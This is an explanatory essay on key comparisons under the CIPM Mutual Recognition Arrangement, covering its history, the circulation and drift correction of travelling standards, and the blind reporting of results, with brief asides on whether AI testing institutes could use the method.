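# Key comparisons and degrees of equivalence under the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, and whether AI institutes could use the same method

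## What problem do key comparisons solve?

In a key comparison, laboratories from several countries measure the same object, or samples of the same material, and publish how far their results lie from a common reference value. The laboratories are national metrology institutes (NMIs), which are responsible for their countries' measurement standards, such as NIST in the United States or PTB in Germany. Since 1999 the results have supported a worldwide mutual recognition arrangement (MRA), under which NMIs recognise each other's standards and calibration certificates. It is called the CIPM MRA after the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, from its French name), which drew it up. Government institutes that test AI models have begun to run joint tests, and whether they could use the metrologists' method depends partly on what it was designed to do.

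Suppose a repair station in Germany services American airliners. Its mechanics check altimeters against a pressure gauge, which a German laboratory calibrated using equipment that PTB had calibrated. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide whether to accept the gauge's calibration certificate. If it refuses, the station must send the gauge across the Atlantic for a second calibration, although nothing may be wrong with the first. If it accepts without good grounds, a fault in a German measurement standard could cause an airliner's altimeter to show the wrong altitude.

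The FAA's guidance called for calibration traceable to a standard acceptable to the FAA, and repair stations abroad needed to know which standards those were. In a letter to the FAA dated 2 March 2004, NIST (2004) recommended accepting a foreign NMI's certificate if the NMI had signed the CIPM MRA, it had shown its competence for the measurement in question through the arrangement, and the uncertainty on the certificate suited the instrument's use. The FAA would judge whether the uncertainty was suitable. Certificates from an accredited commercial laboratory would also be acceptable if the laboratory's own standards were traceable to such an NMI.

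NIST also described a case where key comparisons would not help. The FAA insisted on traceability to NIST itself for the flashing anti-collision lights on airliners. NIST kept the world's only primary standard for the intensity of flashing light, so there was no other standard to compare it with, and a laboratory could not derive the intensity of flashing light from the standard for steady light.

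### What stands on the certificate

Reading the gauge's certificate requires a few terms. The *measurand* is the quantity the laboratory means to measure, specified closely enough for another laboratory to measure the same thing. Here it is the absolute pressure at the gauge's inlet, at 20 °C, once the reading has settled. Its unit is the pascal, from the International System of Units (SI). An NMI realises such units in apparatus and passes them on to users in its country. *Calibration* is the comparison of an instrument with a standard of known value. *Traceability* is the unbroken chain of calibrations behind the result, each with its stated uncertainty. CIPM's *National and international needs relating to metrology* (1998), a report to governments, describes such a chain from the workplace to an accredited laboratory, then to an NMI's working standards, and finally to the national standard.

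Now some numbers, invented for the purpose. The gauge reads 1000.0 hectopascals (hPa) when the laboratory applies 1000.3 hPa, so it reads 0.3 hPa low. The laboratory does not know that 0.3 exactly. Its own reference instrument contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.12 hPa, and the scatter of the gauge's readings contributes another 0.16 hPa. A *standard uncertainty*, written u, is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation, and independent contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

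u = √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20 hPa

The *expanded uncertainty*, U, is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a coverage factor, usually 2, which gives an interval with about 95% coverage. Here U is 0.4 hPa, and the gauge probably reads between 0.7 hPa too low and 0.1 hPa too high. Near sea level, 0.4 hPa corresponds to a little over three metres of altitude, and the FAA can decide whether an uncertainty of that size matters.

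The 0.12 is much harder for the FAA to judge. Part of that figure came down the chain from PTB, which worked it out for itself. An uncertainty statement covers only the sources of error that a laboratory has thought of. If PTB's pressure standard had drifted away from NIST's through a fault nobody at PTB had noticed, every certificate further down the chain would be wrong by the same amount, and an inspector could read all of them without detecting the error. To find it, PTB and NIST have to measure the same thing and compare their results.

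Two national standards never agree perfectly, and, as the CIPM told governments, the most anyone can do is confirm that they are equivalent within specified small limits. To do so for a given quantity, one would want to know where each standard came from, what uncertainty its institute claims, how good the laboratory and its staff are, and how the institute has performed in past comparisons. Doing this for every quantity at every level of measurement would be an impossible amount of work, so experts in each field choose a limited set of "key" comparisons that test the principal techniques. A good result in these supports confidence in related measurements that nobody has compared directly.

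### Why agreements between pairs of countries did not suffice

Metrology had international bodies long before it had key comparisons. Seventeen nations signed the Metre Convention in 1875. It covered only length and mass at first, and its member states still fund and govern the system. CIPM's *Evolving Needs for Metrology in Trade, Industry and Society* (2003) describes how responsibilities are divided.

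| Body | What it is | Part in the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM) | Delegates of the member states, who normally meet every four years | Endorsed the arrangement and invited states to use it |
| CIPM | Eighteen members, each of a different nationality, who act for the member states | Drew up the text, has overall charge, hears disputes that nobody else has settled |
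| International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) | A small laboratory and secretariat at Sèvres, near Paris | Coordinates the work and keeps the public database, the KCDB |
| Consultative Committees | Expert committees of the CIPM, each for one field of measurement | Choose key comparisons and approve the results |
| Regional metrology organizations (RMOs) | Regional associations of NMIs, such as EURAMET in Europe | Run regional comparisons and review their members' claims |
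| Joint Committee of the RMOs and the BIPM (JCRB) | Representatives of the regions, with the BIPM's director in the chair | Coordinates the reviews between regions |

The pressure for a new system came from trade. As tariffs fell in the later rounds of the world trade negotiations, other obstacles became more visible, including the refusal of some customers and regulators to accept foreign measurements. *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015), a history written from inside the BIPM, describes one such refusal as more important than most. Many US regulators wanted calibrations "traceable to NIST", although "traceable to the SI" would have been enough in principle. Manufacturers in Europe and Asia therefore had to get their instruments calibrated through NIST, which added cost and delay, and NIST had to serve a growing number of foreign customers it would have preferred not to have.

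From the early 1980s, the NMIs of the larger trading nations dealt with this by making bilateral agreements with NIST, often after a comparison between the two institutes. NIST then explained the matter to American regulators, frequently case by case, and those it persuaded could accept the foreign calibration.

Bilateral agreements worked for a handful of partners. The CIPM discussed the trend as early as 1983 but hesitated to intervene in what looked like business between pairs of sovereign states. It could see, though, that the number of agreements would grow much faster than the number of institutes. Among n institutes there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 38 institutes make 703 pairs, and the 48 states that belonged to the Metre Convention in 1998 would have made 1,128. Smaller countries would also have waited longest, since a large NMI had little reason to spend scarce staff time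 on a comparison with a minor trading partner. The CIPM reported that the consultants KPMG later surveyed NMIs for the BIPM and estimated that the common arrangement saved each institute about 75,000 euros for every partner with which it had mutual recognition. The figure is notional, since no one ever built the bilateral network it refers to, but the objection to bilateral agreements rests on the number of pairs.

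Meanwhile, accreditation was spreading. Accreditation bodies inspect calibration and testing laboratories and vouch for their competence, and by the early 1990s European industry relied heavily on them to trust certificates across many languages and legal systems. Accreditors asked every commercial laboratory to prove that its equipment was traceable to a competent source, but they had no comparable proof that the source itself was competent. The CIPM described two situations in which this caused problems. A laboratory might have imported a newly calibrated standard, traceable to a foreign NMI, and see no need to have its own country's NMI calibrate it again immediately. Two countries' accreditation bodies might also want to recognise each other, which made little sense if their national standards disagreed. ILAC, the accreditors' international association, asked for a database in which its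 members could look up which institutes were reliable for which measurements.

The NMIs had also begun to organise by region. The Asia Pacific Metrology Programme dates from 1980, EUROMET (now EURAMET) from 1987, the Inter-American Metrology System from 1988, and COOMET, for the Euro-Asian countries, from 1991. These organisations ran comparisons for members whose capabilities did not yet qualify them for the worldwide ones, which typically had room for only ten or twenty institutes. More institutes could therefore take part in comparisons, but an institute might agree well with others in its region while nobody knew how closely that region's results agreed with another's. Finding out required linking the regional results to the worldwide ones.

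Henson treats the American demand, accreditation and the regions as separate pressures that happened to reinforce each other. That seems right. The CIPM's 1998 report, written before the arrangement was signed, discusses accreditation, regional comparisons and the burden of bilateral agreements in much the same terms. It is more diplomatic about the politics, referring to nations that "continue to maintain unique arrangements" for domestic reasons.

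### From a resolution to 38 signatures

By 1986 the CIPM was discussing a modest form of central coordination, but agreement took most of the next decade. The CGPM (1995) took the first formal step in October 1995 with a resolution on world-wide traceability. It recommended that national laboratories, together with the BIPM, carry out enough comparisons to demonstrate the traceability of their standards internationally, that the worldwide and regional comparisons stay connected, and that the regions send their results to the BIPM for publication.

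Henson finds the principles of the later arrangement in this resolution. The delegates asked for evidence and for its publication, but they did not ask institutes to accept each other's certificates. The BIPM added that part when it drafted the arrangement with the CIPM and the directors of the NMIs, and it met some resistance. Many institutes had never had outsiders routinely examine the capabilities they claimed, and not all of them used the international standard for laboratory quality systems, then ISO Guide 25. The drafters also had to rethink how to set a reference value and what "equivalence" should mean. Meanwhile, the Consultative Committees drew up their lists of key comparisons and had identified about seventy by early 1998.

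The directors met at Sèvres from 23 to 25 February 1998. A BIPM record shows that the joint committee of the regions and the BIPM (JCRB) had held its first meeting beforehand, partly to discuss the draft's wording on certificates. CIPM's *Proceedings of the sessions of the 87th meeting* reports that the directors of 38 institutes, all but one of those present, initialled the draft. NIST's director had apparently not initialled it, since the CIPM heard that autumn that he was willing to initial a modified text dated 21 July. The BIPM asked the others whether their initials still held for the new version, and everyone who had replied by then agreed. A few last clarifications followed in February 1999, but the JCRB considered none of them significant.

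A late concern was that the arrangement might itself become a trade barrier, because only members of the Metre Convention could take part and membership cost enough to keep some developing countries out. The BIPM's director had discussed this in Geneva with the secretary of the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade. In response, the CIPM proposed a new status, Associate of the General Conference, which would let a state or economy join the arrangement through its regional organization for as little as a tenth of a full member's minimum contribution. Associates would have no seat on the Consultative Committees.

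On 14 October 1999, at the CGPM's meeting in Paris, NMI directors from 38 states signed the CIPM MRA, as did two international organizations, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the European Union's Institute for Reference Materials and Measurements. Henson counted signatories from 53 member states, 41 Associates and four international organizations as of April 2015. These signatories had brought in another 152 institutes that hold particular national standards in their countries.

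### What the signatories accept, and what they do not

The institutes signed CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), which has two parts. In part one, they recognise the degree of equivalence of each other's national standards, derived from key comparisons. A degree of equivalence is a standard's difference from the reference value, together with the expanded uncertainty of that difference. In part two, the institutes recognise the validity of each other's calibration and measurement certificates for the quantities and ranges listed in the database. An institute may sign only part one.

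Part one commits a director to less than its wording suggests. A director who recognises another institute's degree of equivalence accepts the published number, even if it is large. An institute far from the reference value still has a degree of equivalence, but a worse one. Part two has more practical effect because it covers the certificates that customers receive. For the German gauge, part one covers how PTB's pressure standard compares with the others, while part two covers the certificate PTB issues when it calibrates the commercial laboratory's reference instrument.

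Part two goes further, so it needs more evidence than key comparisons alone provide. The institute must also run a suitable quality system and take part successfully in supplementary comparisons, which cover needs that the key comparisons miss. On that basis, it declares its calibration and measurement capabilities (CMCs), which are statements of what it can measure for customers and with what uncertainty. Other institutes review the CMCs before they are published.

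The CIPM described the document as a technical arrangement among directors, "not a diplomatic treaty". The directors sign with the approval of the authorities in their own countries. The arrangement creates no rights, liabilities or obligations that are binding under national or international law. It covers the institutes that signed and those they represent, and does not necessarily extend to any regulator in the same country. Each institute is entirely responsible for its own measurements, and neither the CIPM, the BIPM nor any regional organization is responsible for the uncertainties that institutes declare. A signatory can leave on six months' notice.

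The FAA was therefore free to ignore the arrangement. The CGPM (1999) had only invited governments to encourage their other authorities to recognise the equivalence that the arrangement demonstrates. Four and a half years after the signing, NIST could offer the FAA a recommendation and some help with checking particular institutes. In *Practical experience of the CIPM MRA*, Redgrave (2006) of the UK's National Physical Laboratory wrote that the arrangement does not bind governments or regulators, and that metrologists would have to persuade them. She considered this perhaps their greatest challenge, and worried that the arrangement might remain something metrologists did for each other.

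The arrangement's light legal form probably made agreement easier, because a director could sign it without waiting for a legislature to ratify it. It also suited the CIPM's aim of providing "a secure technical foundation for wider agreements" on trade and regulation, which governments would make themselves. The arrangement gives a regulator grounds for accepting a certificate, but the regulator still decides whether to accept it.

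### Starting before the evidence was complete

When the directors signed the arrangement, the first round of key comparisons had hardly begun, so there was very little to recognise under the new rules. A key comparison can take years, and waiting for the first round would have left the arrangement unused well into the next decade. The directors instead agreed on a transitional period, to last until the institutes had finished that round and put their quality systems in place.

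During that period, the Consultative Committees reviewed comparisons carried out since about 1988 and entered the ones they approved in the database as provisional degrees of equivalence. The regional organizations reviewed provisional capability claims in a similar way. Some of the old comparisons did not meet every procedural requirement of the new system. Henson reports that the database held 470 key comparisons by May 2004, and that institutes had conducted about one fifth of them before the signing.

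The arrangement's text suggests that it was meant to build on existing trust, so it isn't necessarily a weakness that some of the early recognition rested on evidence gathered under looser rules. The CIPM described the arrangement's function as extending and consolidating a confidence in measurements that already existed worldwide. By then, the leading institutes had compared standards for about a century and knew each other's laboratories and, roughly, each other's weaknesses. The new rules turned that knowledge into a public record that outsiders could consult.

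Quality systems took at least as much effort as the comparisons. Redgrave recalls that only a minority of NMIs had a formal one in 1999, so many had to build theirs while running comparisons and reviewing claims from abroad. Redgrave says the transition ended at the end of 2004, while Henson says it ended at the end of 2003, and two years later for chemistry. The MRA's text tied the end to the completion of the work and gave no date, which may explain the disagreement. The workload continued after the transition, which surprised the large institutes that did most of the work. It led to a review in 2015 and to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016).

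A Consultative Committee chooses a key comparison, and one of the participants, the pilot institute, circulates a travelling standard among the rest, for instance a very stable pressure instrument that both PTB and NIST will measure. Each institute reports its value and uncertainty to the pilot before seeing anyone else's. The participants then compute a key comparison reference value, which the Consultative Committee has to approve. The BIPM publishes the degrees of equivalence, which show how far PTB and NIST each lay from the reference value, and with what uncertainty. Reviewers from other institutes check that the capabilities each NMI claims are consistent with those results, and the claims that pass go into the database. The NMIs recognise each other's certificates within the limits of those claims. An FAA inspector assessing a German pressure gauge can look up the PTB entry behind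 its certificate and decide whether to accept it.

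## What is sent round, and in what order?

PTB and NIST measured the same pressure instrument in a key comparison that ran from March 1998 to September 2001. The instrument was a tungsten-carbide piston, about 20 mm across, in a close-fitting cylinder. When gas holds up the loaded piston, the pressure equals the weight of the load divided by the piston's effective area. A laboratory that knows the weights and measures the pressure with its own standard can calculate the area, and all the participants should get the same answer. If two laboratories get different areas, their pressure standards may disagree, or the piston and cylinder may have changed in transit.

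Organisers try to make the second explanation unlikely through their choice of object and route, and by checking the object along the way.

### What makes a good travelling standard

A travelling standard should keep its value throughout the circulation, which may last two years, and survive vibration, temperature changes and repeated handling. If each participant gets a separate sample, the samples should be alike, or *homogeneous*. Every participant must also be able to measure the standard by its own method. Under the current rules, in BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), the protocol prescribes how to handle the standard and report on it, but need not prescribe how an institute realises its unit. The participants in the pressure comparison all used mercury manometers, but NIST located the mercury surfaces with ultrasound and most of the others used lasers.

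It also helps if the standard resembles what customers send in. The comparison in Lewis (2003), *CIPM Key Comparison CCL-K2 Calibration of long gauge blocks*, was probably too easy in this respect. Gauge blocks are metal blocks whose flat end faces are a known distance apart. Steel expands as it warms, so a laboratory has to correct its result to 20 °C. The organisers supplied expansion coefficients that two institutes had measured beforehand, but customers don't normally know the coefficients for their blocks. For the 900 mm block, using the textbook coefficient at 0.1 °C from the reference temperature would have caused an error of about 63 nanometres (nm), while most results agreed to within 50 nm. The comparison may therefore have made the institutes' ordinary services look more alike than they were, and the length committee's working group decided not to supply such data in future.

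The most serious limit is stability, as the pressure comparison showed. That comparison, CCM.P-K2, was the second key comparison in pressure under the Consultative Committee for Mass. Perkin, Picard and colleagues report in *CCM Key Comparison CCM.P-K2 Pressure (10 kPa to 120 kPa) Absolute Mode* that calibrations before the start, at the BIPM and at the pilot, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), showed some erratic changes and differences that nobody could readily explain. A replacement was potentially available, but not in time to test it before the scheduled start. Later calibrations looked better, as if the instrument had needed running in, so NPL and the BIPM went ahead.

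By April 1999, after four participants had finished, NPL found that the effective area at the highest pressures had shifted by about 15 parts per million. The organisers considered stopping, but carried on because of the work already done and the time needed to obtain and test a replacement. To allow for the instability, they added an uncertainty equal to the standard deviation of NPL's four calibrations, about 7 parts per million at 100 kPa. Eight of the nine participants had reported standard uncertainties between 1.9 and 4.5 parts per million at that pressure, so the instrument was less reliable than most of the standards under test. Perkin and colleagues concluded that the comparison could not distinguish the participants' standards finely enough to fully support their claimed capabilities.

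An instability of 7 parts per million matters much less for less demanding uses. The German altimeter gauge in the earlier invented example had a standard uncertainty of 0.2 hPa at 100 kPa (1000 hPa), or 200 parts per million. The instability would not hide an error large enough to affect that gauge.

### Loops, stars and batches

The simplest route is a loop, in which the standard goes from the pilot to each participant in turn and then back to the pilot. In CCL-K1, an earlier comparison of short gauge blocks, 20 blocks went round a single loop between March 1998 and March 1999, according to the BIPM. A loop needs few journeys, but the pilot may measure the standard only at the start and the end. If its value has changed, the pilot can't tell whether it changed gradually or suddenly, or which participants measured it after the change.

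In a star, the standard returns to the pilot after every visit. If there are 11 participants besides the pilot and each set of measurements takes a month, including transport, a loop takes 13 months and a star takes 23. The pilot also has to measure the standard 12 times in a star instead of twice, but it can trace any change to a single visit. CCL-K2, the long gauge-block comparison, used a compromise between the two, in which four steel blocks travelled in regional loops and went back to NPL after each region.

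Organisers can also save time by running several loops at once, each with its own standard. *A Survey of Key Comparisons* (Hornikova and Guthrie, 2006) covers 85 comparisons completed by the end of 2004. In one, PTB sent three sets of weights, each to four or five institutes, and measured all three sets itself. Two institutes in different loops never measure the same object, so comparing them depends on the pilot's measurements, which adds uncertainty.

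*Report to the CCT on Key Comparison 4* (Nubbemeyer and Fischer, 2002) describes the temperature comparison CCT-K4, in which 12 institutes compared cells of very pure aluminium and silver between January 1998 and March 2000. While the metal in such a cell freezes, its temperature stays almost constant, at about 660 °C for aluminium and 962 °C for silver. PTB, the pilot, first had its master cells carried to NIST, to KRISS in South Korea and to NPL. Each of those three then circulated its own cells within a group.

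For aluminium, the Canadian, Italian and French institutes each had a standard uncertainty of about 0.5 millikelvin (mK). Canada and Italy were both in NIST's group, and the difference between their results had an expanded uncertainty of 2.05 mK. France was in NPL's group, so the chain of measurements between Italy and France ran through NIST's cell, the master cell and NPL's cell, which raised the expanded uncertainty of their difference to 3.12 mK.

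NIST had also remeasured its cells between visits, as in a star comparison. Nubbemeyer and Fischer called this exemplary because it made drift easy to check. The other two groups had passed their cells from one participant to the next, which made checking for drift harder and less accurate.

In chemistry there is often no single object to circulate, because analysing a sample uses it up. The pilot prepares a batch, divides it into bottles and sends some to each participant. Everyone can measure at about the same time, and a lost parcel affects only one institute. But the pilot has to show that the bottles are alike. If their contents vary by 1%, say, the comparison cannot show that two laboratories agree much more closely than that. Chemical comparisons made up 31 of the 85 in the survey by Hornikova and Guthrie. (Copies of a frozen AI model would travel in much the same way.)

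Sometimes the participants send in their own standards. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) mentions two comparisons of the kilogram as different institutes now realise it from the Planck constant. The institutes determined the mass of their own weights and sent them to the BIPM, which compared them all on the same equipment. Each weight makes only one round trip, but its mass must not change on the journey, and each additional participant adds to the BIPM's work.

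For voltage, the BIPM instead takes its own quantum standard to each institute. Salzenstein and colleagues cite a comparison with Finland, reported in 2021, in which the two 10-volt standards agreed within a combined uncertainty of 2.5 parts in ten billion. The voltage references that laboratories normally ship would drift by more than that in transit. Because the BIPM has to visit each institute separately, it runs these comparisons as a continuing programme rather than a single circulation.

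### Correcting for drift

If a travelling standard drifts steadily, the pilot laboratory can correct for the drift. In an example with invented numbers, a pressure instrument travels from the pilot to institute A, then to institute B, and back to the pilot. At each stop, the laboratory applies 1000 hPa and records how far the instrument reads above the laboratory's own standard.

| Day | Laboratory | Instrument reads high by (Pa) | Pilot's value on that day, interpolated (Pa) | Difference from pilot (Pa) |
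|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pilot | 10 | | |
| 100 | A | 15 | 14 | +1 |
| 200 | B | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| 300 | Pilot | 22 | | |

The pilot's value x rose from x₀ = 10 Pa on day t₀ = 0 to x₁ = 22 Pa on day t₁ = 300. If the drift was steady, its value on any day t in between lies on a straight line:

x(t) = x₀ + (x₁ − x₀) × (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

For A this gives 10 + 12 × 100/300 = 14 Pa. A found 15 Pa, which is 1 Pa more than the pilot would have found that day, while B found 1 Pa less than the pilot would have found on B's day. The correction reverses their order, since B's uncorrected value was 2 Pa higher than A's.

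The interpolated value has an uncertainty too. Say the pilot's measurements repeat with a standard uncertainty of 1 Pa. (The pilot's pressure standard may also be off by a constant amount, but that cancels when A is compared with B.) On day 100 the first pilot measurement has a weight of 2/3 and the last a weight of 1/3, so together they contribute √((2/3)² + (1/3)²) × 1 = 0.75 Pa. The drift may not have been perfectly steady, and the pilot allows another 1 Pa for that. If A's own standard uncertainty is 2 Pa, the uncertainty of A's difference is:

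√(2² + 0.75² + 1²) = 2.4 Pa

If the pilot has no good reason to trust the straight line, it can skip the correction and assume that the instrument's value was equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 22 Pa. The standard uncertainty for such a range is half its width divided by √3, here 6/√3 = 3.5 Pa, which raises A's total to √(2² + 3.5²) = 4.0 Pa. A third pilot measurement on day 150 would help to test the straight line. A value near 16 Pa would support it, while a value of 21 Pa would mean that most of the change came early and that A was about 2 Pa below the pilot instead of 1 Pa above.

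*Gauge blocks by interferometry* (Kang, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) reports a regional comparison in which 20 gauge blocks went to 11 institutes around Asia and the Pacific in 2020 and 2021. The 18 short blocks showed no significant drift, but the two long ones shrank by 39 and 49 nm a year, which is within the tolerance for blocks of their grade. The organisers therefore let the reference value for each long block follow a straight line over time. They took the slope of the line from measurements by the pilot, KRISS, and its height from all the participants' results. The method needs at least three pilot measurements, and KRISS had made only two with its interferometer, so it used a third from a different instrument.

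In CCL-K2 and CCT-K4 the organisers made no such correction and widened the uncertainties instead, using the same half-width rule as in the example. NPL measured changes of 22 to 40 nm in the four long blocks. Lewis added some smaller effects, such as the compression of the steel by air pressure at different altitudes, and arrived at standard uncertainties of 7 to 14 nm for the blocks themselves. PTB had reported the smallest measurement uncertainties of any participant, 13 to 21 nm, so for PTB the wear and drift of the blocks mattered almost as much as its own measurement. Decker, Lewis and colleagues (2006) add in *Evaluating Results of International Comparisons* that the organisers included the blocks' uncertainty when they compared each result with the reference value, but not when they tested whether the results were consistent.

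The allowance for the aluminium cells in CCT-K4 was an expanded uncertainty of 1.0 mK, which raised NIST's standard uncertainty from 0.19 to 0.54 mK. The allowance for silver was only 0.4 mK, and Nubbemeyer and Fischer were surprised that aluminium's was larger. Part of the reason may be that one of the three loops used for the aluminium figure ended with a measurement on a thermometer that had broken and become unstable after repair.

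A straight line would not have described the drift in the pressure comparison. At 100 kPa, NPL's four calibrations gave effective areas of 335.7505, 335.7457, 335.7457 and 335.7472 mm², a fall followed by a partial recovery. The protocol had not specified which calibration counted as NPL's own result, so the organisers ruled out the first and last as monitoring measurements and chose between the other two at random. Perkin and colleagues note that if the organisers had chosen the first or last, NPL would have disagreed with the reference value over part of the range.

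### Damage, customs and the calendar

Measuring a standard can also wear it out. To measure a gauge block by interferometry, a laboratory usually "wrings" it, pressing a polished end face against a flat plate until they stick. The blocks in CCL-K2 were almost undamaged at the start but picked up more scratches as they went round, and NIST could not wring one end of them well enough to measure. Lewis judged that the blocks would not have withstood many more measurements, which supported the decision to admit only about a dozen institutes.

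Accidents can force a change of plan. In CCT-K4, KRISS's silver cell broke at the Chinese institute, which supplied one of its own, and the loop had to start again. KRISS's aluminium cell broke in Australia after the last participant had measured it but before its final check, so nobody could measure its drift over the whole loop. In the Asia-Pacific comparison, the first institute after the pilot dented both faces of the 400 mm block. The pilot let later participants measure at the dent, measure beside it and correct the result, or decline. The Japanese institute measured at both points and found no difference. Hornikova and Guthrie found that damage and substitutions often complicated a simple plan, and recommended simple designs with enough redundancy to survive a breakage.

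Under the BIPM rules, organisers should decide in advance what happens if a standard fails or a participant runs late, and whether to test the standard at a few institutes first. Such a trial is useful only if the organisers can act on the results. In the pressure comparison, they found the problem but had no tested replacement. In the Asia-Pacific comparison, they skipped a full stability check, partly because they could not replace any blocks that drifted.

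Under the rules, hand-carrying is also desirable, and in some cases essential. A standard sent as freight needs a warning note on the package, because shipping staff may otherwise open it. The case for the long gauge blocks weighed more than 10 kg, but airlines allowed it in the cabin if they were told in advance, and it contained chamois gloves in case customs officers wanted to handle the blocks. Lewis credits hand-carrying with preventing damage in transit, and suspects that booked flights helped people keep to the timetable. Agreeing on the protocol had taken two years, partly because of arguments over hand-carrying.

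Many standards cross borders on an ATA carnet, a customs document for temporary imports. It must be presented when leaving one country and entering the next, and it must not be packed in the case with the standard. In the Asia-Pacific comparison, the carnet wasn't used properly between Hong Kong and Malaysia, and the blocks had to continue without it. They reached Malaysia in January 2021 and Indonesia, the next stop, in June. Customs also delayed the long gauge blocks entering Russia, which is partly why that comparison took 23 months instead of the planned 18.

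The BIPM now limits the total circulation to 18 months, except in exceptional circumstances, so that results are ready for the Consultative Committee's next meeting. Of the comparisons described here, only the single loop of short gauge blocks would have met this limit; the pressure comparison took 42 months. When participants measure the same standard one after another, the rules also suggest a cap, typically three institutes per region. With six regional organizations, that makes 18 institutes, which at a month each would take the full 18 months and leave the pilot no time to check the standard.

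## How are results kept blind until the draft report?

In the invented drift example, institute A found that the travelling instrument read 15 Pa high, with a standard uncertainty of 2 Pa, and sent it on to institute B. If B knew A's figure, it might recheck its equipment after getting 25 Pa but not after getting 16 Pa. The two results could then agree better than the two standards do. To prevent this, the pilot keeps each result from the other participants until everyone has submitted theirs.

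### What a laboratory has to hand in

The pilot drafts a technical protocol before the circulation starts, and the Consultative Committee's working group reviews it. The BIPM rules call for the protocol to include instructions for handling the standard, a list of the quantities to measure, the form for reporting them and the main sources of uncertainty that every participant must evaluate. The protocol also states which capability claims a good result can support ("how far the light shines"). It proposes a method for calculating the reference value, though Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, recommended choosing the method only after the data are in.

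A must report within six weeks of the end of its measurement period. The pilot includes a value in the draft report only if it comes with an uncertainty and a complete *uncertainty budget*, which lists each source of uncertainty and its size. A's budget might contain 1.5 Pa for the height of its mercury column, 1.0 Pa for the mercury's temperature and 0.9 Pa for the scatter of its readings, which combine to √(1.5² + 1.0² + 0.9²) = 2.0 Pa. The gas analysis group of the chemistry committee, CCQM, also wants a full account of how the laboratory measured and calculated. The electricity committee's *Guidelines for Planning, Organizing, Conducting and Reporting Key, Supplementary and Pilot Comparisons* (CCEM, 2017) provide for a letter to the institute's director if a report is more than three months late and, in the worst case, for removing the institute from the comparison.

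The pilot reads the results as they arrive, because an odd value may be the first sign that the travelling standard has failed. So it knows everyone's results long before the other participants do.

### The check for numerical errors

Suppose someone at laboratory A typed 51 Pa instead of 15 Pa, while the other laboratories' values all lie between 10 and 22 Pa. The pilot laboratory asks A to check for numerical errors, but doesn't tell A whether its value looks high or low, or by how much. A finds the typing error and corrects it. If the 51 Pa came instead from a leak in A's pressure standard, A will find no numerical error, and the result stands.

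If the pilot had told A that its result was about 35 Pa too high, A could have looked for an explanation for a 35 Pa difference and stopped when it found one. The length committee also rules out multiple changes, which would give a laboratory repeated chances to "guess" the correct value (Lewis and Eves, 2022, *Running of MRA comparisons in length metrology*). (AI institutes, by contrast, debugged their joint tests together.) *Guide to preparation of Key Comparison Reports in Dimensional Metrology* (Lewis and Coveney, 2020) gives the laboratory four weeks to reply and adds that the check may reveal a fault in its calibration service, which could be affecting customers.

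The check probably makes the results look slightly more consistent than the laboratories' work was. The pilot asks only about values that look wrong, so a mistake that moves a value towards the others goes unnoticed. Early in the circulation, the pilot also has little besides its own measurement to compare results with.

The guidelines of the Consultative Committee for Photometry and Radiometry (CCPR, 2019) have all participants check their data, whether or not anything looks odd. The pilot first returns each laboratory's values for the laboratory to confirm. It then circulates "Relative Data", which show whether a laboratory's measurements are consistent with each other but hide how they compare with the pilot's.

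Suppose a laboratory measures three lamps and gets 1.012, 1.011 and 1.019 times the pilot's values. The pilot divides each ratio by their mean, 1.014, and sends out 0.998, 0.997 and 1.005. The laboratory can see that the third lamp differs from the other two, but not that its results are on average 1.4% above the pilot's. It can then check whether the lamp changed on the journey or someone made a mistake. If it finds an error, it may correct its result at this stage, and the final report records the change and the reason.

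An error that affects all three lamps equally, such as a wrong calibration factor, cancels out in the division. If the pilot notices such an error, it may send a general warning to all the participants, but it can't tell them whose result is in doubt.

### Three versions of the report

Once all the results are in, the pilot prepares Draft A, which gives each laboratory's result under its own name. In a worldwide comparison, Draft A also includes the proposed reference value and degrees of equivalence. Participants normally first see each other's results at this stage. For length comparisons, Lewis and Coveney recommend that the first version be a plain spreadsheet of the results, so that everyone can check that the pilot copied them correctly before the analysis starts. The pilot then revises Draft A until all the participants agree on it. The agreed text becomes Draft B, which becomes the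 Final Report once the Consultative Committee approves it.

| Version | Who may see it | What may change | Can it support a capability claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | Participants only | Copying errors, the analysis and the wording; results only in narrow cases | No |
| Draft B | The Consultative Committee; participants may also publish the measured values | Whatever the committee asks the pilot to revise | Yes, for a key comparison |
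| Final Report | Everyone | An institute can seek a better result only in a new comparison | Yes |

Some rules are stricter than the table suggests. A supplementary comparison can support a claim only once its Final Report is in the database. For length comparisons, Lewis and Eves require the committee's working group to approve Draft B before anyone uses it for a claim. The reference value and degrees of equivalence also remain confidential until the committee approves them. This protection is limited because anyone with all the measured values could estimate the reference value fairly well.

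The photometry timetable allows six months from the last measurement to Draft A and another four to Draft B. The mass committee's *Guidelines for approval and publication of the final reports* (CCM, 2022) also sets a general limit of six months for Draft A. A laboratory that measures early in an 18-month circulation may therefore wait about two years to find out how it did. The Final Reports used to appear in a supplement to the journal *Metrologia*, but since the end of 2025 the BIPM has published them on its website's *CIPM MRA Comparison reports* page.

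### Correcting or withdrawing a result

Suppose Draft A shows institute A at 51 Pa, far above everyone else. If the pilot miscopied A's result of 15 Pa, A can have it corrected. If the leak caused the high reading, A can't change or withdraw the result, even if it has since found the leak and knows the result is wrong.

The BIPM rules allow withdrawal only if all the participants agree and the reason is unrelated to the laboratory's performance, such as excessive drift or a malfunction in the travelling standard. In photometry, a laboratory reports its error to the pilot, which documents the correction in an appendix. The pilot may then leave the result out of the reference value, but the original result stays in the report. The length committee is slightly more lenient and lets the pilot accept corrections of numerical blunders after Draft A, if the report describes them. *EURAMET Guide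 on Comparisons* (Schmid, Sega and colleagues, 2021) explains that laboratories in the European organization's comparisons sign a form in advance, accepting that their results will appear in the final report even if they are unsatisfactory.

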